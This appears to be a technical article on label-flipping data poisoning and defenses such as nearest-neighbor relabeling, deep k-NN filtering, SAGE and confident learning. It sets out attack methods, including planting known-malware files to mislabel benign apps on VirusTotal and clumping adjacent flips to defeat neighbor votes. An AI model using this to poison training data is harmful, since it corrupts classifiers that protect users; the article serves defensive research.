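# Label sanitization and relabeling defenses against label-flipping poisoning

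## Flipped labels and what a defender can do about them

Label sanitization means finding suspect labels in a machine-learning training set and then relabeling, removing, down-weighting or skipping the examples that carry them. It defends against label-flipping attacks, a kind of data poisoning in which someone with influence over the labels changes some of them so that a model trained on the data makes errors. Dataset builders use the same tools to deal with honest annotation mistakes.

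In supervised classification, a model assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail for an email, or malware or benign software for an Android app. Developers collect examples, label each one with its class, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The algorithm has no other information about which class is correct. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) recounts experiments in which deep networks fitted completely random labels with zero training error and then failed on new data. Weight decay and dropout, two standard precautions against overfitting, did not help.

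A label flip is a training example whose label an attacker has changed without changing its features, the measurements that the model receives as input. Other poisoning attacks alter the features, or both the features and the label. Because the underlying item, such as an email or an app, is real, nothing in a flipped example's features shows that its label is false.

### How outsiders come to control labels

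Few developers label all their data themselves. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) contrasts ordinary computer security, which keeps outsiders out of a system, with dataset building, which often invites them in. Even a feedback button can let outsiders supply labels. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammer groups that reported huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Any such report that reaches the training data unchecked is a label flip in the strict sense.

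Researchers have measured a route to flipped labels in malware detection in more detail. The website VirusTotal stores uploaded files and scans them with more than 70 commercial antivirus engines. People who build malware datasets commonly label a file malicious when the number of engines flagging it passes a threshold. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, exploited the fact that many engines recognize known malware by a fingerprint of the file. They added one tiny file that the engines already knew as malicious to the resource folder of each of a set of benign Android apps, where it did not affect what the app did. They uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, and every one was flagged, by 13 of 62 engines on average. As a control, they repackaged 20,284 apps without the extra file, and no engine flagged any of them.

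This is not a pure flip, because the app's file changes. But the three feature extractors that Lan and colleagues studied ignore the resource folder, so the model receives the same features with the opposite label. They simulated the training stage to avoid polluting public data. With 6,575 mislabeled apps among about 33,000, a linear classifier held to a 1 percent false-alarm rate caught 57.3 percent of malware, down from 92.4 percent. With 328 mislabeled apps, it still caught 91.4 percent. They picked the apps at random, so these figures do not show how much damage a more careful choice could do.

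Wrong verdicts can also spread from one engine to another. The antivirus company Kaspersky created 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. According to Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, the company's own account, up to 14 other vendors flagged the ten files after ten days. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), from the rival firm ESET, points out that several of those vendors flagged only one or two. Even so, a dataset builder who counts engines as independent votes will sometimes count one mistake several times. Kaspersky Lab (2015) stated that an unknown source exploited this weakness in 2012 by uploading bad files to VirusTotal, which caused false alarms at several vendors.

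### The attack as an optimization problem

Let the training set contain m examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ), where x stands for the features and y for the label. The attacker replaces the labels y with new labels y′ that differ from y in at most p places. The number p is the flip budget. Training on the altered set produces a model with parameters w(y′), and the attacker wants the labels that solve

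maximize over y′: the average loss of w(y′) on correctly labeled validation data, subject to #{i : y′ᵢ ≠ yᵢ} ≤ p.

The loss grows as the model's outputs move away from the true labels, and it stands in for the error rate. Choosing which labels to flip is a two-level problem, because the attacker has to train a model to evaluate each candidate set of flips. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, state the problem for two classes with exactly p flips. The training sets in their experiments had 100 points, which gives about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of 20 flips, so they use a greedy search that adds one flip at a time.

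Paudice and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the learning algorithm, the loss, the training data and the features. They call this unrealistic in practice but defend it as a worst case, which is reasonable for a defender who wants assurance. An attacker may instead want to target a single input or plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a label of the attacker's choosing when a trigger appears in the input. Zhao and colleagues cite FLIP, a framework that plants backdoors by changing only the labels.

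### Random mistakes and chosen ones

Most methods for coping with wrong labels come from research on label noise, where the errors are accidental. That research mainly uses three models of how the errors arise, which *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) summarizes. K denotes the number of classes and η the error rate.

- **Symmetric noise:** every label stays correct with probability 1 − η and otherwise moves to one of the K − 1 other classes, each with probability η/(K − 1).
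- **Class-conditional (or asymmetric) noise:** the probabilities depend on the true class, so that annotators may often call a truck a car and almost never call it a frog.
- **Instance-dependent noise:** the probabilities depend on the example too, so that a blurred truck goes wrong more often than a sharp one.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) favors the last of these models, arguing that hard or degraded examples are naturally mislabeled more often.

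In adversarial label noise, an attacker chooses the flips for their combined effect on the trained model. Any fixed set of flips is formally a case of instance-dependent noise with probabilities of zero and one, but benchmarks draw errors from a noise process that does not depend on the model trained later, and they report performance averaged over a few draws. A random draw of 50 labels from 1,000 will almost never pick the 50 that do the most harm, and a good average over random draws does not limit the worst case. Excellent results on all three noise models therefore do not show that a method works against an attacker.

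*Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) simulated datasets with several labelers, some of them malicious, and found that three leading methods for noisy labels failed as the malicious share grew. A method that tracked which labeler supplied each label held up much better, but it also failed once there were enough malicious labelers. A two-stage version of that method resisted malicious labels but did poorly on natural noise, and it needed a third stage to handle both. *BadLabel* (2023) notes that earlier label-flipping attacks, which go back to 2010 work on spam filters, targeted simple linear models with two classes. It designs an attack for deep networks with many classes to challenge the noisy-label methods directly.

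Even so, adversarial noise has not become a standard test. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) lists four common types of label noise, which are the three above and open-set noise, where the example's true class is missing from the list of labels. *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels* (2014) uses "adversarial" differently, to describe swaps between classes that a model easily confuses, which is class-conditional noise.

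### Four responses to a suspect label

Suppose a detector has marked some labels as suspect. The available responses are easiest to compare through the quantity that training minimizes, a weighted sum of losses

Σᵢ vᵢ · loss(model(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the weight vᵢ is 1 for every example in ordinary training.

Relabeling keeps vᵢ at 1 and replaces yᵢ with another label. Filtering sets vᵢ to 0 before training starts, which deletes the example. Down-weighting sets vᵢ between 0 and 1, which reduces the example's influence without removing it. Sample selection resets each weight to 0 or 1 at every training step, so an example skipped early may return later.

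Relabeling is the most demanding of these defenses because the defender must both identify a wrong label and find the correct one. The replacement often comes from a model trained on the flipped data, so it may repeat the false label. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026), which combines relabeling with down-weighting, tracks this failure with its own measure, the share of wrongly labeled examples for which the proposed replacement matches the wrong label.

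### What the attacker knows about the defense

Surveys of poisoning usually sort attackers by what they know about the victim's model. Zhao and colleagues call full knowledge of the model and its training data white-box, partial knowledge grey-box, and query access alone black-box. For label sanitization, what the attacker knows about the defense matters more.

The defense-unaware attacker, at the bottom of that scale, chooses flips to harm an undefended model. An attacker further up knows the type of defense but not its settings. For example, the attacker may know that the defender compares each label with those of similar examples, but not how many examples are compared or how similarity is measured. An attacker at the top knows the exact defense and all its settings, and can test candidate flips against it before choosing which to use. Attackers at the upper two levels are adaptive flippers.

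How much an attacker knows about the learner is easy to confuse with how far the attacker accounts for the defense, and an attack is often high on one and low on the other. Paudice and colleagues' greedy attacker, for example, knows everything about the learner and ignores the defense. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) argue that so-called optimal attacks in general are designed around the learning algorithm alone and ignore any filtering before it. They found that outlier detection removed many of the points such attacks produce. Label flips did less damage to an undefended model but were much harder to detect, so they did more harm once the filter was in place.

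Any defense is limited against an attacker who can flip enough labels. If the attacker flips every label in a two-class set, the result looks exactly like a clean set with the class names exchanged. To detect this, the defender needs a trusted set, which is a small set of examples whose labels the defender has verified and the attacker cannot change.

### Counting what a defense gets right

An invented example shows how the responses differ. An attacker has flipped 50 of the labels in a two-class training set of 1,000 points. A detector flags 80 points, of which 40 have flipped labels and 40 have correct ones, so it misses 10 flips.

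| Response to the 80 flagged points | Total training weight | Weight on wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Filtering | 920 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Down-weighting to 0.25 | 940 | 20 | 2.1% |
| Relabeling | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |

Filtering removes 40 flipped examples and 40 correct ones, leaving 920 points that include the 10 missed flips. Relabeling those 80 examples instead corrects 40 labels and makes the other 40 wrong, because with two classes a changed label can only become the opposite one. With the 10 missed flips, 50 labels are wrong, as many as before.

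Precision is the share of flagged points whose labels really are flipped, here 40/80 or one half. Recall is the share of flipped labels that the detector flags, here 40/50 or 0.8. Write F for the number of flips, D for the number of flagged points and π for the precision. Relabeling removes πD wrong labels and adds (1 − π)D new ones, which leaves

F − πD + (1 − π)D = F + D(1 − 2π).

This is smaller than F only when π exceeds one half. Recall does not affect this condition, so a detector that finds every flip still increases the number of wrong labels if most of the labels it flags are correct.

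Filtering requires much less precision than relabeling. It leaves F − πD wrong labels among N − D points, where N is the size of the training set, and that share is below F/N whenever π is greater than F/N. In the example, any precision above the 5 percent expected from random flagging is enough. Relabeling requires even more precision when there are more than two classes, because the defender may spot a flip and then choose the wrong replacement. If a fraction q of the flipped labels that the defender changes receive their true class, precision must exceed 1/(1 + q), which is about 0.59 at q = 0.7.

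Precision and recall depend on the threshold the defender sets for calling an example suspect. Many detectors give every example a suspicion score, and researchers then often evaluate the whole ranking. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall, so it puts more weight on the highest-scoring examples. Its value under random scoring is roughly the share of flipped labels, 0.05 in the example.

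AUROC and AUPRC can give very different impressions of the same detector. If the detector above has only two scores, flagged and not flagged, its AUROC is about 0.88, which sounds good, but its AUPRC is about 0.41. AUROC is high because the 40 false alarms are a small fraction of the 950 correct labels, even though they make up half of the labels the defender would change.

All of these measures count labels, but some flips do more harm than others, and the 10 that the detector missed might be the most harmful. So a defender also needs to measure the retrained model's accuracy, which is the share of correctly labeled test examples it gets right after training on the sanitized data. Even accuracy can fail to reveal an attack on a narrow target. Lan and colleagues added five slightly altered copies of the TikTok app, all labeled as malware, to their training data (these were not pure flips,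 since each copy had one extra feature). At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the linear classifier then flagged the real TikTok in every run, while its overall malware detection rate went from 92.5 to 92.1 percent.

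## Relabeling by nearest neighbors

Nearest-neighbor defenses treat a label as suspect when the most similar training examples have a different one. Suppose an email is labeled legitimate, but nine of the ten emails closest to it are labeled spam. The legitimate label is probably wrong if emails of the same class tend to lie close together and wrong labels are a minority in that neighborhood. An attacker who can change only labels has little influence over the first condition but controls the second by choosing which labels to change. These methods usually measure similarity by distance in a feature space, the numerical representation of the examples, and a poor representation weakens them all.

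### From deleting examples to changing labels

The k-nearest-neighbor classifier (k-NN) gives a new example the most common label among the k training examples closest to it. Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, used the same vote to clean the training set. For each training example, he found the k nearest others and took their majority label, breaking ties at random. After computing all the votes, he deleted every example whose label disagreed with its neighbors' vote. He then gave each new example the label of the nearest remaining example.

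Wilson studied editing in a setting where every label is correct but the two classes overlap, so some examples of one class lie among examples of the other and mislead a single-neighbor rule. Editing improves the classifier by deleting examples that are atypical but correctly labeled. The Bayes risk is the error rate of the best possible rule, which still makes some errors when classes overlap. For two normal distributions centered at −2 and 2, Wilson calculated that editing with three neighbors brings the error rate to about 10 percent above the Bayes risk when the training set is very large.

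Paudice and colleagues applied the vote to label flips, and they relabel suspect examples instead of deleting them. Their algorithm has two settings, the number of neighbors k and a threshold η between 0.5 and 1 (η is not an error rate here). It takes each training example in turn:

1. Find the k nearest neighbors among the other training examples, by Euclidean distance.
2. Find the most common label among those neighbors and the share of them that carry it.
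3. If that share is at least η, give the example that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

The defender can repeat the whole pass until no label changes.

The threshold η sets how large the majority among an example's neighbors must be to replace its label. With k = 11 and η = 0.8, at least 9 of the 11 neighbors must agree. With two classes and η = 0.5, the threshold has no effect, because the more common label always has at least half of the votes. The algorithm then replaces every example's label with the majority label of its neighbors.

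Paudice and colleagues tested different values of k and η on one dataset. Larger values of k worked better when the attacker had flipped many labels, and smaller values were slightly better when there were few flips or none. The choice of η mattered more. Raising η weakened the defense because fewer labels changed, while low values slightly reduced accuracy on clean data.

### The test against greedy flips

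At each step of the greedy search, the attacker tries flipping each unflipped label in turn, retrains the classifier each time, and keeps the flip that most increases the loss on validation data. Choosing 20 flips among 100 training points this way takes 1,810 training runs, which is fast for a linear classifier but very slow for a large network.

The experiment used three two-class datasets and a linear classifier. For each dataset, Paudice and colleagues made ten random splits with 100 points for training, 100 for validation and the rest for testing. They set η to 0.5 and chose the k that performed best on the validation points, whose labels the attacker could not change.

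| Dataset | Features | Error with 20% flips and no defense | Error with 20% flips and relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreastCancer | 30 | 2.8 times the clean error | Similar to the clean error |
| MNIST, handwritten 1 against 7 | 784 | 6.0 times | Very slightly above the clean error |
| Spambase | 54 | 4.5 times | Similar to the clean error |

When there was no attack, relabeling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels. Paudice and colleagues consider this loss acceptable in exchange for security, which is reasonable given these figures.

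The results show that a neighbor vote can undo strong label flips by an attacker who, like this one, ignores the defense. They do not show whether it can undo flips by an attacker who adapts to it.

The defender's trusted validation set was also as large as the training set, at 100 points, though Paudice and colleagues describe it as small. A defender with 100 verified labels could train on them and ignore the untrusted data. Paudice and colleagues did not compare relabeling with this option, so the experiment does not show how much the relabeled data added.

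### Are harmful flips isolated?

Paudice and colleagues base their argument for the defense on the expectation that an aggressive attacker will flip points far from the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one class to the other. Such a point lies deep inside its true class and far from genuine examples of its new label, so it looks like an outlier.

This argument concerns the distance from a flipped point to the boundary and to genuine points with the same label. However, the vote depends on how many other flipped points are nearby, and several can lie close together deep inside a class.

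Random flips rarely do this. Consider a region where all the examples truly belong to one class and an attacker flips 20 percent of the labels at random. The number of flipped labels among k neighbors then follows a binomial distribution. For k = 5, the chance that at least 3 of the 5 neighbors are flipped is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058.

With η = 0.5 every example takes the majority label of its neighbors, so relabeling reduces the share of wrong labels from 20 percent to about 5.8 percent. With 11 neighbors, the share falls to about 1.2 percent. A stricter threshold corrects fewer flipped labels, as in the experiment. At k = 11 and η = 0.8, a flipped label changes back only if at most two of its neighbors are flipped, which happens about 62 percent of the time.

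An attacker who flips adjacent points can cause the defense to add wrong labels. Suppose six points of the same true class lie close together and away from the rest, so that the five nearest neighbors of each are the other five. The attacker flips four of them. Each flipped point has three flipped neighbors and two unflipped ones, so it keeps its false label. Each unflipped point has four flipped neighbors and one unflipped one, so the defense gives it the false label too, and all six points end up mislabeled.

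With three flips instead of four, each flipped point has three genuine neighbors and recovers its true label, while each genuine point has three flipped neighbors and gets a false one. The false labels therefore move to the other three points. If the defender keeps repeating the pass, using the labels from the previous pass as votes, the false labels move back and forth and the procedure never converges.

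By the same arithmetic, for any odd k, (k + 3)/2 flips are enough to capture a whole closed group of k + 1 points when η = 0.5.

| k | Share of labels wrong after relabeling 20% random flips | Adjacent flips needed to capture a group | Wrong labels in the group after relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 4 | 6 |
| 11 | 1.2% | 7 | 12 |
| 25 | 0.04% | 14 | 26 |

Increasing k almost eliminates the errors left by random flips, but the number of adjacent flips an attacker needs to capture a group grows only in proportion to k. In a training set of 100 points with a flip budget of 20 and k = 5, random flips would leave about 6 wrong labels after relabeling. Five captured groups would leave 30, which is 10 more than the attacker flipped.

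Real points seldom form closed groups. Points at the edge of a group have correctly labeled neighbors outside it, so the attacker needs more flips than the table gives, or the defense will correct some of those at the edge. Thirty wrong labels in tight groups may also do less harm than expected from their number to a linear classifier, which cannot bend its boundary around each group. A deep network can fit such groups and may then misclassify new inputs that fall inside them. Paudice and colleagues leave coordinated flips and flips chosen to avoid detection to future work.

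A higher threshold stops small clumps of flipped labels from spreading but can leave them uncorrected. At k = 11 and η = 0.8, the defense changes a genuine label only when at least nine of its neighbors are flipped. It also fails to correct four adjacent flips, because each has three flipped neighbors and only eight genuine ones, one short of the nine votes needed.

The defender cannot simply increase k until the vote relabels every plausible clump of flipped points, because this would also relabel genuine pockets of the other class. A clump and a pocket can have exactly the same positions and labels, and any rule that uses only positions and labels must treat them alike.

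### Do mistaken changes fall evenly on both classes?

Paudice and colleagues accept that their algorithm will change some correct labels where the classes overlap. They expect these changes to affect a similar fraction of examples in each class, so the classifier should lose little accuracy. They report test error but not the number of labels changed in each class, so they do not check this expectation directly.

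An attacker can bias the vote by flipping labels in only one direction. If half of the examples in an overlap region belong to class A and half to class B, thoroughly mixed, a vote of five neighbors is equally likely to go either way. If the attacker then flips one in five of the A labels to B, 40 percent of the labels in the region are A and 60 percent are B, and a vote of five goes to B about 68 percent of the time.

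With η = 0.5, the defense changes about 68 percent of the remaining correct A labels to B but only about 32 percent of the correct B labels to A. The attacker's flips raised the share of B labels in the region from 50 to 60 percent, and the defense raises it to 68 percent. Unequal class sizes can bias the votes in the same way without any attacker, because the larger class wins most of the votes where the classes overlap.

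### How many flips a vote can tolerate

The margin of a vote gives an exact limit on what flips can do to it. If label a has s_a votes and the runner-up b has s_b, flipping one neighbor from a to b narrows the gap by two. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove that a k-NN prediction stays the same as long as the number of poisoned training examples is at most

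⌈(s_a − s_b)/2⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A tie-breaking rule that favors a can add one when the gap is even. The theorem also covers attackers who add, remove or alter examples, since each poisoned example corrupts at most one vote.

A unanimous vote of 11 withstands up to five flips, and a vote of 8 to 3 withstands up to two. The same limits hold when the votes are counted on the flipped data, so a defender who has only that data, but can put an upper limit on the flip budget, can find the votes that the attacker could not have changed.

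Few votes pass this check in a small dataset, because the attacker may use every flip in one neighborhood. A budget of 20 flips requires a gap of at least 41 votes, and so at least 41 neighbors. In the experiment by Paudice and colleagues, that would have been two fifths of the training set, and a vote among so many neighbors is a poor guide to the labels near any one point.

Jia and colleagues partly avoid this by considering several test examples together. A flip in one neighborhood may not help the attacker in another, so an attacker with three flips might be able to change either of two predictions but not both. They prove joint bounds for a variant of k-NN in which every training example within a fixed radius votes. With 1,000 arbitrarily poisoned examples in MNIST, certifying predictions jointly rather than separately improved the guaranteed accuracy by 15.1 percent. The bounds do not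 cover a separate classifier trained on relabeled data, which Paudice and colleagues use.

*Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues, 2023) studies the attacker's problem of choosing at most m label flips in a two-class set of n points so that k-NN mislabels as many of those points as possible. Apart from whether a point may vote on its own label, this count is the number of wrong labels that relabeling leaves at η = 0.5. An attacker who solved this problem would therefore know which flips leave the most wrong labels after that version of the defense.

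For any chosen ε, their algorithm comes within εn wrong labels of the maximum on average. It randomly cuts the space into small clusters so that few points are separated from any of their k nearest neighbors. It tries every possible set of flips within each cluster, then divides the budget among the clusters by dynamic programming, which builds the best overall plan from the best plans for the parts.

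The running time is n · 2^(2^O(d + k/ε)), where d is the number of features and k is the number of neighbors. It grows only linearly with the number of points, n, but the other factor makes the algorithm impractical. With two features, five neighbors and ε = 0.1, the inner exponent is a constant times 52. Ihara Centurion and colleagues report no experiments, and their result is best read as a theoretical benchmark. An attacker does not need the optimal attack, since a few well-placed clumps of flipped labels are enough to change the majority vote.

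### Filtering with a network's own features

Euclidean distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same thing. In *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020) therefore train a preliminary neural network on the available data and represent each example by its logits, the class scores the network produces before converting them to probabilities. They keep an example only if its label matches the majority label of its k nearest neighbors in logit space, then train a new network on the remaining examples.

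The method can work without a trusted set. When there is one, it trains two preliminary networks, one on 70 percent of the trusted examples and the other on those examples plus the untrusted data. It uses the remaining 30 percent of the trusted examples to decide whether to include the untrusted data when training the network that supplies the logits. All the trusted examples go into the final training set.

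Like Wilson's method, this one deletes examples, so it leaves fewer wrong labels than relabeling with the same vote. In the earlier region with 20 percent random flips and five neighbors, a flipped label survives filtering only if most of its neighbors' labels are flipped too. About 1.5 percent of the labels left after filtering are wrong, compared with 5.8 percent after relabeling, but filtering discards almost a quarter of the data. *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) returns to correcting labels to keep those examples in training. To make the vote more reliable, it selects reference examples with a low cumulative training loss.

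Bahri and colleagues also prove a guarantee for two classes. They allow an arbitrary set of corrupted points, added to n ordinary ones, and measure how far apart the corruptions are by S, the smallest distance between any two of them. The guarantee applies wherever the probability of the more likely class exceeds one half by at least Δ. At all such points, with probability at least 1 − δ, a label agrees with the k-NN vote exactly when it is the more likely label there, provided that

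K₁ · log²(1/δ) · log n / Δ² ≤ k ≤ K₂ · min(S^D, Δ^(D/α)) · n.

Here D is the number of dimensions of the feature space, K₁ and K₂ are constants that depend on the data distribution, and α describes how smoothly the class probabilities change across that space. The lower limit on k makes the vote large enough to average out chance variation. The upper limit keeps the neighborhood small enough that the class probabilities barely change within it and it contains few corrupted points. The proof also assumes that the density of examples stays above some positive level throughout the region they occupy, and that this region never becomes arbitrarily thin.

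The upper limit on k rules out clusters of corrupted points. As two corrupted points move closer together, S shrinks toward zero, and the upper limit eventually falls below the lower one, so no value of k satisfies the conditions. A single pair of adjacent flips is enough to void the guarantee, even though two flips would hardly affect a vote of 500. The condition is therefore much stricter than the vote requires, and it tightens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. In ten dimensions, halving S divides S^D by 1,024.

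The theorem also takes distances as given, but in the actual method they may come from a network trained on the flipped labels, so flips can change which neighbors vote as well as how they vote. The guarantee separates likely labels from unlikely ones, so a correct label fails the test if most similar examples belong to the other class.

Bahri and colleagues tested how the spacing of mislabeled points affects accuracy in a simulation with two features. They combined 100 clean points from two normal distributions with 100 mislabeled points on a square grid, and classified new points by a vote of their ten nearest neighbors. Accuracy fell as they tightened the grid, and they needed more clean points to compensate. Half of the training labels were wrong, which is an extreme rate, but the simulation isolates the weakness an adaptive flipper would exploit.

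The experiments used standard datasets with labels corrupted at random. When a false label was equally likely to be any class, filtering usually beat the alternatives. Among the methods that retrain a model, it had the lowest error in 27 of 33 combinations of dataset and trusted-set size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, filtering reduced the area under the curve of test error against noise rate from 6.74 to 5.03 when 5 percent of the data was trusted. Results changed little over a wide range of k.

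The method did worse on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, when all mislabeled examples from a class received the same false label. Mislabeled neighbors from the same class then share a label, which wins votes more easily. The examples to mislabel were still chosen at random, and an attacker who selected them could concentrate the errors further. Bahri and colleagues call deep k-NN filtering "safe and dependable" for removing problematic examples. Their evidence supports that for scattered annotation errors, but they did not test the method against an attacker.

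### Comparing examples with verified ones

A clump of flipped labels survives nearest-neighbor relabeling because the flipped labels count in the vote. If only verified examples could vote, flipping more labels would no longer help the attacker. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) develops a defense along these lines, in which experts inspect a few training examples and mark each as clean or poisoned. For images in ten classes, its standard verified set has only 22 examples, two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poisons.

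SAGE represents images with a network trained beforehand on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100. For each unverified example i, it computes the cosine similarity to every verified example j, which depends on the angle between their feature vectors. The suspicion score is a weighted average,

score(i) = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) · gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)),

where gⱼ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean example, and a larger τ gives more weight to the closest matches. The defense removes every example that scores at least 0.5.

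Han and colleagues tested SAGE on seven attacks, all clean-label, meaning the attacker alters the images slightly but leaves their labels correct. Against the three attacks on CIFAR-10 that target a single test image, SAGE detected on average at least 480 of the 500 poisons while removing fewer than 1,000 of the 50,000 images. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5 percent of trials. SAGE was less effective against four backdoor attacks, whose success rates after filtering ranged from 13 to 46 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE detected about half of the poisons from the one attack tested.

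None of these attacks flips labels, and the score would not detect a flip directly because it depends on an example's features and not on its label. At best, SAGE could identify a region where the attacker has concentrated flips and remove everything there, including correctly labeled examples.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Deep k-NN, a different defense from the filtering method of Bahri and colleagues. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2020) designed it in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning Attacks* to remove clean-label poisons whose labels disagree with those of their neighbors, and reported that it detected over 99 percent of them in two attacks. In the comparison on CIFAR-10, it detected at most 219 of 500 poisons on average, so its success depends heavily on the attack and the setup. Han and colleagues also write that it offers no advantage when an attacker manipulates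 labels. That claim is too strong if applied to neighbor votes in general, since Paudice and colleagues used one to recover nearly all of the lost accuracy.

SAGE has not been tested against an adaptive attacker either. Han and colleagues discuss an attacker who spreads the poisons out so that they no longer resemble the verified ones, but they leave the experiment to future work and claim no protection against an attacker who knows the verified set. A version for label flips would have to compare each example's label with the labels of similar verified examples. Clumping would not corrupt this comparison, but with two verified examples per class, many unusual but correctly labeled examples would have no close match to support their labels.

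## Confident learning and labels that held-out predictions contradict

Confident learning treats a label as suspect when a model that never trained on the example confidently predicts another class. The model's predictions depend on everything it has learned about a class, rather than on the handful of similar examples used in a nearest-neighbor vote. A few flipped labels on adjacent examples may therefore barely change its predictions, even if they would be enough to change the result of the vote.

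The prediction has to be held out because a network that has fitted a false label may repeat it. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) built a procedure around held-out predictions and released it as the open-source package cleanlab.

### The algorithm

Let p̂(j; x) be the held-out probability that example x belongs to class j, N the number of examples, and Nᵢ the number with label i. The procedure has five steps.

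1. **Cross-validation.** Split the data at random into parts, called folds. For each fold, train a model on all the others and record its predicted probabilities for the examples in that fold. Northcutt and colleagues used four folds.
2. **Thresholds.** For each class j, take all the examples labeled j and average their predicted probabilities of class j. This average is the threshold tⱼ.
3. **The confident joint.** Build a table C with one row per given label and one column per estimated true class. Count an example labeled i in cell C[i][j] if p̂(j; x) ≥ tⱼ. If it reaches the thresholds of several classes, use the most probable of them. If it reaches none, leave it out.
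4. **Calibration.** Rescale each row to match the number of examples with that label, and divide by N:

   Q̂[i][j] = (C[i][j] / Σₖ C[i][k]) · Nᵢ / N.

The matrix entries sum to 1 and estimate the joint distribution of given and true labels. The off-diagonal entries sum to the estimated share of wrong labels. Confident learning then prunes suspect examples and trains a new model on the rest, giving more weight to classes that lost more examples.

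The thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. If the model gives high probabilities to spam in general, the spam threshold rises, so an email needs a higher spam probability to count as spam.

Northcutt and colleagues compare several pruning rules. Their default removes every example counted off the diagonal of C. *Prune by class* uses Q̂ only to estimate the number of errors in each class, then removes that many examples from the class, starting with those whose given label has the lowest predicted probability. *Prune by noise rate* does the same for each pair of classes, starting with the examples for which the other class leads the given one by the widest margin. Another rule removes only the examples that both of these select. As a baseline, they flag any example whose most probable class differs from its label.

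Cross-validation takes the most computation because it trains one extra model per fold. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) treats it as a design choice and examines whether the method needs it.

### Ten emails by hand

In this invented dataset, an attacker has flipped the label of one spam email, the loan offer, to legitimate. The other nine labels are correct.

| Email | Given label | p̂(spam) | p̂(legitimate) | Counted as |
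|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize notice | Spam | 0.95 | 0.05 | Spam |
| Pill advertisement | Spam | 0.90 | 0.10 | Spam |
| Fake bank alert | Spam | 0.85 | 0.15 | Spam |
| Bulk newsletter | Spam | 0.70 | 0.30 | Neither |
| Scammer posing as a colleague | Spam | 0.25 | 0.75 | Legitimate |
| Meeting invitation | Legitimate | 0.05 | 0.95 | Legitimate |
| Family letter | Legitimate | 0.10 | 0.90 | Legitimate |
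| Project report | Legitimate | 0.20 | 0.80 | Legitimate |
| Delivery notice | Legitimate | 0.30 | 0.70 | Legitimate |
| Loan offer (flipped) | Legitimate | 0.90 | 0.10 | Spam |

The spam threshold is the average of p̂(spam) over the five emails labeled spam, which is 3.65/5 = 0.73. The legitimate threshold is 3.45/5 = 0.69. The newsletter's probabilities are below both thresholds, so the table of counts covers only the other nine emails.

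| Given label | Counted as spam | Counted as legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 3 | 1 |
| Legitimate | 1 | 4 |

Calibration turns the spam row into 0.375 and 0.125 and the legitimate row into 0.10 and 0.40. The estimated share of wrong labels is 0.125 + 0.10, or 22.5 percent, compared with a true share of 10 percent.

The default rule removes the loan offer, whose label was flipped, and the scammer's message, whose label is correct. The scammer's message is a hard example because it was written to look like ordinary office mail. Filtering both emails leaves eight correct labels. Relabeling both would correct the loan offer's label but make the label on the scammer's message wrong.

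The flip also helped cause the false alarm. The loan offer's low p̂(legitimate) of 0.10 lowers the legitimate threshold. If the offer had kept its spam label and the predictions were the same, that threshold would be 3.35/4, or about 0.84, and the scammer's message at 0.75 would fall below it.

### When recovery is exact

Northcutt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the off-diagonal cells contain exactly the wrong labels. Write p(i|j) for the probability that an example of true class j carries label i. The basic theorem requires three things:

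- Noise is class-conditional, so every example of class j has the same chance p(i|j) of receiving label i, independently of the others.
- The held-out probabilities equal these rates exactly, so that p̂(i; x) = p(i|j) for every example x of class j.
- For each class i, p(i|i) is larger than p(i|j) and p(j|i) for every other class j. In words, label i is likelier on examples of class i than on those of any other class, and class i receives its own label more often than any other label.

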